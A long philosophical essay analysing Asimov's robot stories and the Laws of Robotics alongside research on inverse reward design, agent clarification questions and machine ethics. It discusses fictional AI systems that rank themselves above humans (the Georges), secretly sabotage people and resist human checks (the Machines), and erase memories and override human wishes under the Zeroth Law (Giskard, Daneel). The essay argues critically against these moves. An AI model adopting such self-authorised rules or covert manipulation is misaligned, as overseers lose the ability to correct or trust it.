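A robot with a list of conditions takes the content of an order as given and decides only whether to obey it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the instruction as evidence about what somebody wants. The instructions in the paper are reward functions, which give a robot points for what it does, and the robot tries to maximise its points. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function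 literally may drive into it.

Their robot starts from the assumption that Alice chose a reward function that works well in the places she had in mind. In symbols, if w is a possible true goal and s is the reward function that she stated, then

P(s given w) is proportional to exp(β × V)

where V is how well a robot that followed s would do in those places, judged by w. The number β represents how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from s to the likely values of w.

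Alice tested the robot in places without lava. "Lava is fine" and "lava is terrible" therefore fit her reward function equally well, so the robot can't learn from it which one she meant and remains uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this uncertainty with cautious planning, in which the robot avoids routes that would be bad under some likely goal. In a simulated grid world called Lavaland, their robot went around the lava, even in versions where Alice had given it no way to label lava.

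The same reasoning would have saved the hyperspace ship's control bar. Whoever wrote the order was probably picturing a man at the controls. For a man, "pull as hard as you reasonably can" and "pull hard enough to set the trigger" mean the same thing in practice, so "firmly" could mean either. The two instructions differ only for a robot with ten times his strength. A robot that noticed this would have started gently and pulled harder until the trigger was in place, which is acceptable on either reading.

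Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people understand each other in conversation. If someone tells you that some of the apples are red, you will probably infer that some are not, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Similarly, an engineer who wanted a pull that no human could manage would surely have said so.

The method has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't think of will also go around a harmless patch of gravel. It also depends on a prior, meaning the probability the robot gives each possible goal before it sees the instruction. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes very little about what the true goal could be, but it still assumes a prior. When the instruction doesn't distinguish between two goals, the prior determines which one the robot considers more likely. If the prior gives zero probability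 to the possibility that the person giving the instruction wants somebody dead, no evidence will make the robot suspect murder.

Suppose the robot did suspect Leebig's purpose. Inverse reward design is a method for serving a person's real goal instead of the stated one. Leebig says he wants an experiment with milk, but he really wants to kill a man. A robot that inferred this and simply served his real goal would be a better accomplice than the robots he had. Working out what a speaker wants makes a robot more obedient, in a sense, but it makes the robot safer only if the robot then checks the goal against something like the First Law.

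### Asking

A robot that is unsure what an order means can ask. Researchers have recently tested how often language models ask when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses tasks from *LHAW* (2026), which deliberately leaves out information the agent needs. In one experiment, three models had a tool for asking the user questions, and each worked through 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

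More capable models have since appeared, and the figures don't directly measure how well a model understands people. An agent that didn't ask might have guessed correctly or found the missing detail in a file. But every task had something missing, and Gemini 3 Flash is unlikely to have always filled the gap by itself. The timing of the questions is also a little worrying. When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came about halfway. Asking that late may be fine for a spreadsheet, but a robot might already have bent the bar before it asked what "firmly" meant.

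*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell a complete instruction from an incomplete one. It randomly removes either the object or its destination from instructions for simulated household chores, leaving orders such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent flags the order as ambiguous, it receives the full version and continues. But "put a mug somewhere" might be a complete order from a person, since someone clearing a table may not care where the mug goes and would find the question annoying.

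In that test, the simulated user always gives the right answer. Real people misspeak and change their minds, which *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) examines. But even a careless user normally wants the agent to understand, so asking helps a robot learn what an order means and what the speaker wants. Asking helps much less in finding out whether the speaker is a murderer. An honest person and a poisoner will both say that the liquid is harmless, so the answer barely changes the probability of a poisoning. The robot would do better to ask someone else, such as the man about to drink it.

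### Whose judgement?

A robot that did all of this would be relying on much more than the Laws. Clarke argues that, because the meaning of words depends on context, a robot must use judgement to interpret its orders, and even to decide "whether and to what extent the laws apply". The poisoning example supports his argument, because the robot needed a figure for how common poisoners are, a list of clues, and a figure for how bad it is to refuse honest people. Two robots with identical Laws but different figures would treat the same glass of milk differently, so on this view most of the ethics is in the figures.

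The obvious reply is that this is true of all obedience, including human obedience. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, an interviewer points out to Briggs that soldiers train to follow orders but must also use their judgement when an order seems illegal, and Briggs agrees. If a stranger asks a waiter to slip something into a customer's drink, the waiter is in the same position as Leebig's robot, and nobody thinks his employer should have given him a rule for it. Kant argued more generally that rules can't supply the judgement needed to apply them, because a rule for applying a rule would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end.

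This is a good defence of robots, since it shows that they would need only what a conscientious waiter also needs. It gives less support to the idea that the Laws are a formal model, because a waiter's judgement has a great deal of law and custom behind it. Sean Welsh, a philosopher of robotics who discusses the Laws with Bartneck, points out that human legal systems have far more than three laws, and he mentions the legal idea of a "reasonable person". If the customer dies, a court can ask what a reasonable waiter would have suspected. Baley's version of the First Law has no such standard, because it excuses any robot that didn't actually know.

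Engineers could extend the First Law to cover what a robot should have suspected as well as what it knew. A robot could then no longer avoid duties by not asking questions. But the engineers would have to decide what a robot should find suspicious, and that varies from place to place. An order to forget may sound sinister on Earth but be routine on Solaria, where people go to great lengths to keep away from each other.

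## "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" and "The Bicentennial Man": who counts as human

A robot that judges whether an order is suspicious will probably also have to judge the person who gives it. In Asimov's "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a company builds robots that can do this, and the robots conclude that they themselves are the humans who matter most. "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) also depends on what "human being" means. Asimov printed the two stories next to each other in *The Complete Robot*, calling the first "Robot-as-Menace" and the second "Robot-as-Pathos".

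In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the law bans robots from Earth, and the government gives their manufacturer two years before taking it over and closing it. Keith Harriman, the director of research, thinks the Second Law is the main difficulty. Robots in space took orders only from experts, but on Earth they would also get orders from children, criminals and decent people who don't understand what they are asking for. His newest robots, the JG series or "Georges", therefore weigh traits such as a person's age, intelligence, social position and sense of responsibility. A new George obeys everyone, then gradually learns whom to obey. Opponents of robots dislike this too, because a robot that prefers one person's orders to another's brands somebody as inferior.

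Harriman asks George Ten for a solution, and George Ten asks for George Nine to check his thinking. They propose cheap robotic birds that eat a single species of fruit fly and are too simple to need the Laws. The government is delighted, and Harriman expects that people who get used to robot birds will one day accept robots shaped like men. He puts the two Georges in storage with just enough power to whisper to each other, and their next conversation takes a month.

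### The Georges' argument

It runs roughly as follows:

1. The Second Law tells a robot to obey human beings, but people give conflicting orders, so the robot must decide whom to obey.
2. Two people who look the same may differ in intelligence, education, maturity and responsibility. Appearance, composition, size and shape therefore cannot settle the matter.
3. "A human being" in the Second Law must mean a human being whose mind, character and knowledge make him fit to give the order. If several people are involved, it means the fittest.
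4. The First Law protects all human beings, but if somebody has to come to harm, the fittest should suffer least.
5. Disregarding shape and form, each George finds the other the fittest reasoning individual he has met.
6. The Georges' brains can tell metal from flesh, but their need to disregard shape and form is stronger.
7. The Georges are therefore human beings within the meaning of the Laws, and they take priority over the others.

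The argument goes wrong between steps 3 and 5. Let H(x) stand for "x is human" and F(x) for "x is fit to give the order". Under step 3, the robot must obey x if H(x) and F(x) are both true, so fitness is an extra requirement for humans to meet. In step 5, the robot looks for the fittest of all reasoning individuals, human or not. Similarly, if a school offers a prize to its best pupil and tells the examiners to ignore the candidates' appearance, a brilliant child from another school still can't win it. Step 2 doesn't help, because it shows only that a robot can't use appearance to decide which human to obey, not that a human could be made of anything.

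Step 6 fills the gap with George Nine's report of which of two tendencies in his brain is stronger. On the weighing reading, the stronger tendency determines what he will do, so the argument may be quite accurate as a forecast even though it fails as reasoning. Harriman's engineers gave him the need to look past appearances and apparently assumed that he would do so only when judging human beings.

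Step 5 also rests on poor evidence. George Ten says he dare not judge the question himself and wants an opinion from outside his own thoughts. But George Nine, whom he asks, is nearly the same model and has spent most of his life in the company's buildings.

In step 4, George Nine changes the rule without saying so. Harriman had explained that ordinary robots "go by numbers", so that harming one talented young artist is better than harming five elderly people. The Georges were supposed to consider quality as well as quantity. George Nine's version leaves out quantity, so a robot that followed it literally would let a million people come to harm to spare one individual slightly fitter than any of them.

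The Georges conclude that they and their successors must dominate. This seems to go further than step 7, since everyone else still has the First Law's protection whenever there is no conflict, but conflicts would be easy to find. If George Ten is human, dismantling him is killing, and the First Law's inaction clause requires George Nine to prevent it. Keeping a robot in existence has moved from the lowest priority to the highest without any change to the Third Law. Harriman had told George Ten that even the most valuable robot must destroy himself for the most useless human being, and that nobody could tamper with this.

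### One definition, three Laws

All three Laws depend, directly or through the other two, on who counts as human, so changing that definition changes what the Laws require even if their wording stays the same. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the Solarians have built robots that recognise only people with a Solarian accent as human. These robots attack visitors from other planets without breaking any Law as they understand it.

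Suppose that a visitor from Earth tells a robot to dismantle another, very advanced robot:

| Who is human, for this robot | Must it obey the visitor? | Would dismantling the other robot harm a human? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | Dismantles it |
| Anyone with a Solarian accent | No | Only if the other robot has the accent | Ignores him |
| Any sufficiently fit mind | Only if he is fit enough | Yes | Refuses |

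Clarke quotes a line from the novel in which the Laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". The robots discussing this foresee "measureless destruction" if different robots have different narrow definitions of "human", and they settle on a definition that includes all members of the species. According to the website Asimov Reviews, the idea also appears in *The Naked Sun* and *Foundation and Earth*, but Asimov explored it most thoroughly in the story of the Georges.

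Defining humans by species would have stopped the Georges at step 5. But a robot can't observe species directly, and in an emergency it has to rely on what it can see or hear. An accent is a bad test because it is easy to fake and most people don't have the right one. Appearance is much better, but it would fail with a robot like Daneel, whom Leebig mistook for a man.

Harriman could also have left out the judgement, as his predecessors did, but then his robots would have obeyed any child or criminal. Conscious Entities' *The Three Laws Revisited* (2009) suggests that the problem may be general, because a robot intelligent enough to understand and apply the Laws may not be one whose obedience can be guaranteed. The Georges illustrate this, though one fictional design can't show that every robot able to judge people would come to rank itself above them.

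### Andrew and the bullies

Andrew, the robot in "The Bicentennial Man", also wants to count as human, but he wants equality rather than priority. He first serves Gerald Martin, whom he calls Sir. He is a gifted woodcarver, which the manufacturer attributes to luck, and he earns enough to offer to buy his freedom. A court grants it. Sir is hurt and says he will give Andrew no more orders except "Do as you please."

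After Sir's death, Andrew sets out for the library wearing clothes and gets lost. Two young men order him to undress, then to stand on his head, then to lie where he fell. They talk about taking him apart, and one thinks it would be fun to order Andrew to do it himself. Before they can, Sir's grandson arrives and scares them off by threatening to tell Andrew that they plan to kill him (the grandson). Andrew later says he couldn't have hurt them because he could see they weren't attacking anyone.

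If they had given the order, Andrew would have had to obey. The Second Law outranks the Third, and he couldn't fight back without possibly hurting them. (Asimov adds that the order would have had to be forceful enough, which suits the weighing reading better than a strict ranking.)

Andrew might still have had grounds for refusing. Sir's order to do as he pleased was an order too, and Andrew had once told Sir's daughter, whom he calls Little Miss, that her father's earlier order took precedence over hers. But Sir is dead, and the Laws don't specify whether an order still applies after the person who gave it dies. Clarke notes that in several stories a robot may disobey an order to destroy itself if its destruction would harm a human. Losing Andrew would certainly have hurt Little Miss, who is over eighty by then. If hurt feelings count as harm, as they did for Herbie, the First Law overrides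 the order. In one of the later novels, robots with a stronger Third Law would question such an order and demand a legitimate reason for it.

The first two of these defences depend on another person, either an owner who once gave the right order or a friend who would grieve. A robot with neither has only the Third Law, which as written can never override a stranger's idle order.

Little Miss has her family fight for a change in the law, and the World Legislature eventually passes one that, under certain conditions, forbids people to give orders that harm robots. The penalties are weak, and the Laws of Robotics stay the same.

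### "The greater death"

Andrew replaces his metal body with an organic one, but the legislature still won't declare him human, because his brain is positronic. He asks Chee Li-hsing, a sympathetic congresswoman, whether a brain could be defined as anything "capable of a certain level of thought", and she tells him it won't work. His definition is close to the Georges', but it sets a minimum standard instead of a ranking, so everyone who meets it counts equally.

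Andrew decides that the real barrier is his immortality and has a surgeon alter his brain so that it will run down in about a year. Li-hsing objects that this violates the Third Law. He replies that he had to choose between the death of his body and "the death of my aspirations and desires", and that saving his body by accepting "the greater death" would have violated the law.

This argument has some merit. A robot whose body kept working after its brain was wiped would hardly have protected its own existence, so "existence" must cover more than the body. But Andrew's mind was in no danger. Without the operation, he would have gone on wanting to be a man for centuries, as he already had for most of two. That might have been miserable, but it would have been existence, whereas the operation ends his desires along with his life.

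Andrew also undermines the argument a moment later. When Li-hsing asks how the operation can be worth it, he says that if it doesn't bring him humanity, it will at least end his striving, "and that will be worth it, too". He considers the operation worthwhile even if his aspirations come to nothing, so he isn't having it to save them.

Andrew's reading of the Third Law is mostly evasion. If the Law protected whatever a robot most wanted, it would hardly add to the restraints of the First and Second Laws. Andrew has a better defence under the Second Law, since Sir ordered him to do as he pleased. That defence doesn't give any word a new meaning, but it works only if Sir's order is still in force.

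The operation also depends on a shift in the meaning of "human". The surgeon is a robot, and it refuses to damage Andrew because he looks like a man. Andrew removes this First Law objection by saying "I, too, am a robot", then orders the surgeon to operate. It obeys because he looks so much like a man. The surgeon thus treats Andrew as a robot under the First Law and as close enough to a man under the Second. In a formal model with a single definition of "human", the surgeon would either have had to refuse to harm him or have been free to ignore his order.

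### Anderson's argument

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2005), in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, uses Andrew's story to argue that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not the robot has moral standing. Let m stand for "the robot has moral standing", meaning that its interests count in deciding what is right, and u for "the Laws are unsatisfactory". She argues that m implies u and that not-m also implies u. Since either m or not-m must be true, u follows. The argument is valid, so if it fails, at least one of the two implications is false.

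On the first branch, the robot is like Andrew. Anderson goes through requirements that philosophers have proposed for moral standing: the capacity to suffer (Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer), self-consciousness (Kant), the ability to want what one has a right to (Michael Tooley) and the ability to act morally (Tibor Machan). Andrew meets most or all of them. He enjoys carving, quivers when he realises that he can't defend himself, and asks a judge for his freedom. It is therefore wrong to make him a slave, as the Second Law does. Anderson admits that it would be very hard to establish any of this about a real robot, because a sceptic could always reply that somebody had programmed it to behave that way.

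The second branch supposes that the robot has no moral standing. Here Anderson borrows Kant's argument about animals. Kant thought people had no direct duties to animals but had an indirect duty to humanity to treat them well, because a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Anderson thinks the same applies to robots, and more strongly the more they resemble people. The Laws let the bullies mistreat Andrew, and when his rescuer arrives they insult the rescuer too, calling him "pudgy".

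The second branch is weaker. It depends on a claim about human psychology, that mistreating robots makes people treat each other worse, and the insult is thin support for it. The young men were annoyed at the interruption and might have been just as rude if they had been breaking windows. (Anderson also writes that they ordered Andrew to dismantle himself, when in the story they only planned to, but he would have had to obey, so her point survives.)

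In a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), she also concedes that strictly speaking the Laws give humans neither permissions nor obligations, so they do not themselves permit the mistreatment. She thinks it is natural to read them as permissive when there are no other principles about how people should treat robots. But this suggests adding such principles, as the World Legislature does, and the Laws could then stay as they are.

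Someone who regards robots as tools could build a defence on that concession. A good tool is safe, does what its user wants and doesn't break easily, which is roughly what the three Laws require, in that order. Asimov thought of his robots as engineered machines, and nobody objects that a drill can't refuse to cut through its own cable. If cruelty to humanlike robots does make people cruel, the government can forbid it, or manufacturers can make robots that look like birds. And if a robot like Andrew would have rights, manufacturers should avoid building one.

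This answers the second branch reasonably well, but it does less well against the first, because nobody meant to build Andrew and a manufacturer can hardly promise to avoid accidents. The defence also turns the Laws into a specification for a good tool, which needn't represent ethical reasoning at all, so Calvin's comparison with "a very good man" loses most of its point. The Laws would still need a definition of "human" to specify whom the tool must be safe for.

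In a later chapter, *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), Anderson maintains that Asimov rejected the Laws as a basis for machine ethics when he wrote "The Bicentennial Man." Asimov certainly makes Andrew's treatment look unjust, but in his introduction to the two stories he says only that he keeps strictly to the Laws in them.

### Several duties and a learned procedure

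Anderson's alternative comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that morality consists of several *prima facie* duties. Each holds unless it conflicts with a stronger one, and no duty is always the strongest. Ross's list included keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. Some of these would have fit Andrew's case. The Martins owe him gratitude for decades of profitable work, and his ambitions could count as self-improvement, with no need to pretend that they are part of his existence.

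Anderson points out that Ross gives no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. She suggests that a machine could learn one from cases in which ethicists agree on the answer. *Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, describes a first attempt. A small humanoid robot called Nao reminds a patient to take medicine, and has duties to make sure the patient gets the benefit, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's autonomy. A program used cases that people had already judged to derive the principle that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the robot's duty to promote the patient's welfare.

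A doctor enters the maximum harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefit. The robot then tracks how far each duty is satisfied or violated over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maximum harm is 2, that harm builds up evenly over four hours, and that the principle calls for a reminder when it reaches 1. The robot gives the reminder after two hours. If the doctor had entered a maximum of 4, the reminder would have come after one hour.

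The learned principle resembles part of Asimov's ranking. Preventing harm takes priority over the patient's wishes, much as the First Law does over the Second. Promoting welfare takes priority only when a lot is at stake, an intermediate category that the Laws lack. Because the robot can only remind the patient or email the doctor, putting harm prevention first restricts the patient's freedom very little.

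In this design, the learned procedure settles the conflicts that Ross's duties leave open, so most of the ethics depends on the choice of cases. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. If all the cases have such patients, the program has no basis for deciding whether to respect the decisions of a patient with dementia, just as Alice's robot had no basis for deciding whether to avoid lava. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, which was also Harriman's problem with the Second Law.

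Harriman's solution was much like Anderson's, since the Georges also learn how to settle conflicts between orders. The differences favour the Andersons. They think that machines should not decide for themselves where ethicists disagree, their robot finishes learning before it starts work, and its principle is a sentence that anyone can read and object to. But a reader may not see what is wrong with a principle. Harriman might have read "disregard shape and form in judging human beings" and taken it for an admirable rule against prejudice.

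## The Zeroth Law: harming one person to protect humanity

The Georges changed what the Laws required by changing who counted as human. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) and the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots instead replace the individual human being with humanity as a whole.

In the earlier story, four enormous positronic computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the lawyer from "Evidence", is now World Co-ordinator, and he consults Calvin because the Machines seem to be making small mistakes. World Steel has overproduced, the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, and Rama Vrasayana has lost his iodine plant because the Machine never warned him about a more efficient one in the same city. No human can check the Machines' work, because engineers used each positronic brain to design a more complicated one, ten times over. When Byerley asked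 a Machine to explain the steel figures, it answered only that the matter "admits of no explanation".

Byerley has found that people behind these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he wants to outlaw the Society. Calvin disagrees, because a Machine learns how far each executive tends to disobey and adjusts its answers so that his disobedience still produces the right result. She concludes that the Machines are causing the failures deliberately to move their opponents out of important jobs, because losing the Machines would throw the economy into chaos and harm everyone. She says the Machines' First Law has become a law against harming humanity or allowing it to come to harm.

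The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that the Machines technically break the First Law, though only by doing very small amounts of harm. Calvin likewise says that a Machine cannot harm anyone "more than minimally". This fits the case of Vrasayana, who found a job at the new plant with somewhat lower pay, but it fits the canal less well. The engineer there, Francisco Villafranca, had a cave-in after using figures that he said came from the Machine. Nobody died, but a cave-in could easily have killed labourers who had nothing to do with the Society. Unless the Machine could predict that nobody would be underneath, it took a risk far from minimal.

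The Machines must also infer their opponents' intentions, apparently from little more than their membership in the Society. Byerley planned to bar members from responsible posts on much the same evidence, but he at least admitted that this would restrict some civil liberties and expected to ask Congress.

*Robots and Empire* states the new Law outright. According to Fandom's Asimov wiki, the roboticist Kelden Amadiro and his associate Levular Mandamus plan to make Earth's crust dangerously radioactive with devices called nuclear intensifiers. They are Spacers, from the older colonies, and they want to stop the Settlers, the newer colonists from Earth. Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, try to work out the plan. Giskard can read and alter minds. A roboticist named Vasilia discovers this, demands that he come back to her, and threatens to destroy Daneel. During the argument, Daneel formulates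 the Zeroth Law, and Giskard accepts it enough to stop her and erase her memory of his powers.

The robots eventually find the two men on Earth, quarrelling about how fast the radiation should build up. Mandamus wants it to take 150 to 200 years, so that people can leave and nobody will suspect the Spacers. Amadiro wants it about ten times as fast. Giskard knocks Amadiro unconscious and removes his memory of the plan. Mandamus then argues that a slow ruin would be good for everyone, because the Settlers' reverence for Earth is holding them back. Mandamus privately expects the ruin to weaken the Settlers, but Giskard thinks it is more likely to have the good effect Mandamus described, and lets him start the devices. Giskard cannot be certain he is right, and the conflict destroys his brain. Before he dies, he gives Daneel his powers.

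Mandamus's motives hardly matter to this decision, because it depends on how people will live over the next few thousand years. Giskard cannot learn that by reading anyone's mind.

### Does it follow from the First Law?

Let h(x) stand for "the robot harms x or lets x come to harm". The First Law gives the robot a separate duty for every person: O(not h(Alice)), O(not h(Ben)), O(not h(Carol)) and so on. If humanity comes to harm only when some person does, a robot that fulfils all these duties will never harm humanity either. In this sense the Zeroth Law follows from the First and adds nothing to it.

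The Zeroth Law adds something to the other laws only in a dilemma. Suppose that Ben and Carol will come to harm unless the robot harms Alice. To conclude that the robot should harm her, we need another premise, such as that harms to different people can be added up and the robot should minimize the total. With each harm counted as 10 points, the total is 10 if the robot harms Alice and 20 if it doesn't.

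Someone can accept all the duties but reject this premise. Suppose that harming Alice by 10 points would prevent a thousand people from each getting a slight headache, worth 0.02 points. The headaches also add up to 20, so the robot should again harm Alice. A different rule compares people one at a time and protects whoever stands to lose most. It would protect Alice, because nobody else would lose more than 0.02 points.

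If Calvin is right about the danger, the Machines could defend themselves under either rule. Byerley expects "the law of the jungle" to return if people abandon the Machines, and individual people would then presumably lose much more than Vrasayana lost in pay. The Machines have to trade one person's harm against another's, which the list of separate duties does not allow, but they don't have to add up small harms.

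The derivation gets harder if "humanity" means something more than all the people in it. Clarke finds both meanings in the novel, which likens a human life to a thread in a tapestry and includes the question of what one thread is "compared to the whole". He also notes that in the later novels, people whose robots have removed life's challenges become "placid, comfortable, and unmoving". Perhaps this harms humanity, but it is hard to name one person it harms. A robot trying to end this stagnation might have to hurt people to prevent something that harmed none of them, and duties to individuals could not justify that.

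### Constraints and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways to interpret a rule such as "do not kill". It can be a constraint on your own actions or a goal of having as few killings as possible. The goal would require you to kill one person whenever this prevents two other killings, while the constraint would forbid it.

Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* gives the example of a sheriff who can save several innocent people from killers only by killing an innocent person himself. On Nozick's view, the sheriff has no dilemma, because the constraint forbids him to kill and he has no duty to prevent other people from killing, although he may stop them if he can find an acceptable way.

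The First Law combines the two ideas. "May not injure a human being" reads like a constraint, while the inaction clause sets something closer to a goal. A modified Nestor, which lacks the inaction clause, would be in the same position as Nozick's sheriff. An ordinary robot would have both a duty not to kill the one person and a duty not to let the others die. The Zeroth Law, as the robots use it, removes the conflict between these duties by making the constraint part of the goal.

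Constraints face an objection called the paradox of deontology, the term for ethical theories based on duties. If killing an innocent person is so bad, it seems irrational for the sheriff to refuse to kill one when his refusal leads to five such killings.

Nozick replies that this would be irrational only if our rights came from a goal, such as minimising the number of innocent deaths, and he denies that they do. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he instead bases them on people's ability to give their lives meaning by shaping them according to some overall plan. Constraints protect this ability. Someone who uses a person merely as a means to other people's ends ignores that she has her own life to lead. If you have a tooth out today to avoid worse pain next month, you both suffer and benefit. But if the sheriff kills one person to save five, the benefit goes to the others. Nozick adds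 that there is no larger social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only different individual people. The philosopher Eric Mack also treats this distinctness of individuals as central to Nozick's reply to utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the greatest total welfare.

This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality. It also applies to a robot, because it is about what the victim is entitled to, not the killer's moral purity. But it doesn't show that the constraint is absolute. Richard Arneson objects in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Our separateness may be a strong reason not to sacrifice one person for others, but saving a billion lives may be a stronger reason to do it. Nozick himself left open whether a constraint could be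 overridden to prevent a catastrophe.

An engineer could build a constraint with a threshold, so that the robot may kill one person only if doing so would save at least a thousand. This would be a more cautious Zeroth Law than Daneel's. Someone would still have to choose the number, and the robot would have to know that a thousand lives were at stake.

Giskard's two decisions on Earth differ under Nozick's constraint. Amadiro is about to poison a planet, and most people who believe in constraints allow force against an attacker, so Giskard hardly needs a new Law to stop him. But the people of Earth have not attacked anyone, and Giskard lets Mandamus ruin their home mainly for the benefit of people elsewhere. A robot with only Nozick's constraint might have been free to stand by, since Mandamus is the one who starts the devices. The inaction clause forbids Giskard to let him, so Giskard needs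 the Zeroth Law for this decision.

### Were the robots already counting?

A defender of Daneel could reply that the First Law always required robots to compare numbers of people, and was never a list of separate duties. Gerrigel, Calvin and Harriman all talk as though robots make this comparison. Clarke quotes another story in which a character asks what happens if harming one human being would save two others, or "even three billion others". If robots must already count people to apply the First Law, the Zeroth Law may only extend the count to everyone.

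Some counting does seem unavoidable. If one person is drowning on the left and two on the right, and a robot can swim only one way, few people would object if it went right. But a believer in constraints can accept this kind of counting, because the robot doesn't use the person on the left to save the other two. It would be using someone if it pushed them into the river as a float for the two, even if the numbers were the same.

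Gerrigel and Calvin go further and accept killing one person to save more, although both expect it to damage the robot. So the defence succeeds on the narrow point that robots like theirs already weigh harm to one person against harm to another. But the people in their examples are in the house or in the line of fire, and the robot has good reason to expect them to die. Daneel's Law also covers people who don't exist yet and dangers that may never arise.

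### One death against a small chance of a vast number

Suppose that a scientist's research might someday kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and that a robot can stop the research only by killing her. Let p be the probability that killing her prevents the catastrophe. The expected number of deaths prevented is then 8 billion × p. If the robot minimises expected deaths, it should kill her when p is above one in 8 billion:

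| Robot's estimate of p | Expected deaths prevented | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Kills her |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | Kills her |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | Leaves her alone |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | Leaves her alone |

Nobody could say with any confidence which of these estimates is right. In the poisoned milk example, the robots could at least count requests and murders, but a catastrophe of this kind has never happened, so they have no past cases to count. Two careful robots' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, so whether the scientist lived would depend on which robot she met.

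Making the robot more reluctant to kill raises the threshold for p but doesn't make p easier to estimate. If a killing by the robot counts as much as a thousand other deaths, the robot should kill the scientist when p is above one in 8 million. That threshold is still well within the range of guesses for p.

The killing could also make matters worse. Perhaps a less careful assistant would take over the laboratory. If q is the probability that killing the scientist *causes* a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the expected number of lives saved is

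8 billion × (p − q) − 1

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to kill a woman to protect humanity, which numbers 8 billion people and has a 3 in a billion chance of extinction if she lives. If killing her lowers that chance to 2 in a billion, it saves a net seven lives on average, counting her death. If killing her raises the chance to 4 in a billion, nine lives are lost on average. The robot would have to know the difference between the two probabilities when it can't estimate either of them.

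Strict ranking would make this worse, as it did with the trip to the pharmacy. The slightest net reduction in the risk to humanity would justify killing her, and the First Law would rarely affect what the robot does.

The characters in the novel notice some of these difficulties. Giskard objects to Daneel that the First Law "deals with specific individuals and certainties", while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke points out that harm to individuals is often a matter of probability too, but agrees that the probabilities are much harder to estimate for groups.

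Vasilia objects that humanity is an abstraction. She argues that a robot can point to a human being and tell whether it has injured him, but can't do either with humanity. The robots later reply that Giskard can detect the overall hum of mental activity from Earth's population, and that one can imagine a similar hum from everyone in the galaxy. They conclude that humanity is something you can point to. Clarke suspects that robots that learn to reason about abstractions will also become good at sophistry.

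The reply answers only half of the objection. A hum might let Giskard locate humanity, but it might not tell him when humanity was worse off, because a crowded, miserable planet might hum more loudly than a small, happy one. His choice on Earth also mostly affects people who will live centuries later and produce no hum yet.

According to *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012), Daneel later takes a more drastic approach, secretly working to turn humanity into a single, telepathically linked organism whose common good would be concrete and therefore possible to pursue. This might well answer Vasilia. It would also answer Nozick, because there would then be a larger entity that could make sacrifices for its own good. But the plan changes humanity to fit the Law. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that in practice the robots "could never decide" what injured humanity.

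Giskard's collapse is harder to explain as reasoning. He thinks the good outcome is more likely, and a robot that compares expected harms should choose the option with less expected harm and keep functioning. Giskard behaves as though any chance of being wrong counted as a violation, which would make the Zeroth Law impossible to follow in almost every case it covers. Perhaps the strain comes from the First Law, which he has just broken on an enormous scale.

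### A higher law without an author

In the novel, the robots can hardly discuss changing the Laws at first. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* quotes a conversation in which Daneel suggests that if humans can modify the Laws, perhaps robots could do so "under proper conditions". He stops partway through the word "modify", and Giskard faintly tells him to go no further. In another conversation, one of them begins to say that the First Law is not enough, and both fall silent.

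Daneel has realised that roboticists can change the effect of the Laws by defining "human" narrowly, as the Solarians did. But roboticists' ability to change a law does not give robots the authority to change it.

A human could not authorise the change with an order either. A robot would have to obey an order to put humanity first only because of the Second Law, which exempts orders that conflict with the First. The order would therefore not bind the robot in exactly the cases where the Zeroth Law would make a difference.

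Suppose that a robot uses the First Law to judge whether to adopt the Zeroth Law, as it would judge any other action. Adopting it makes the robot more likely to harm someone someday, which counts against it. It may also prevent harm to a larger number of people, but this justifies adopting it only if the robot may already accept harm to one person to prevent harm to others. In that case, the robot doesn't need the Zeroth Law to do so. Otherwise, the First Law forbids it to become a robot that does.

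The robots have no authorised way to adopt the new Law, and the weighing reading better explains how they come to adopt it. Daneel has had two centuries to think about his old conversations with Baley. Repeated argument might gradually have strengthened one potential in his brain until it could override another. This would explain why the robots first freeze, then manage to state the new Law, and finally act on it. But it describes a change in the robots' values rather than a conclusion drawn from their existing ones. It is also hard to reconcile with Gerrigel's claim that engineers know exactly how a positronic brain will respond.

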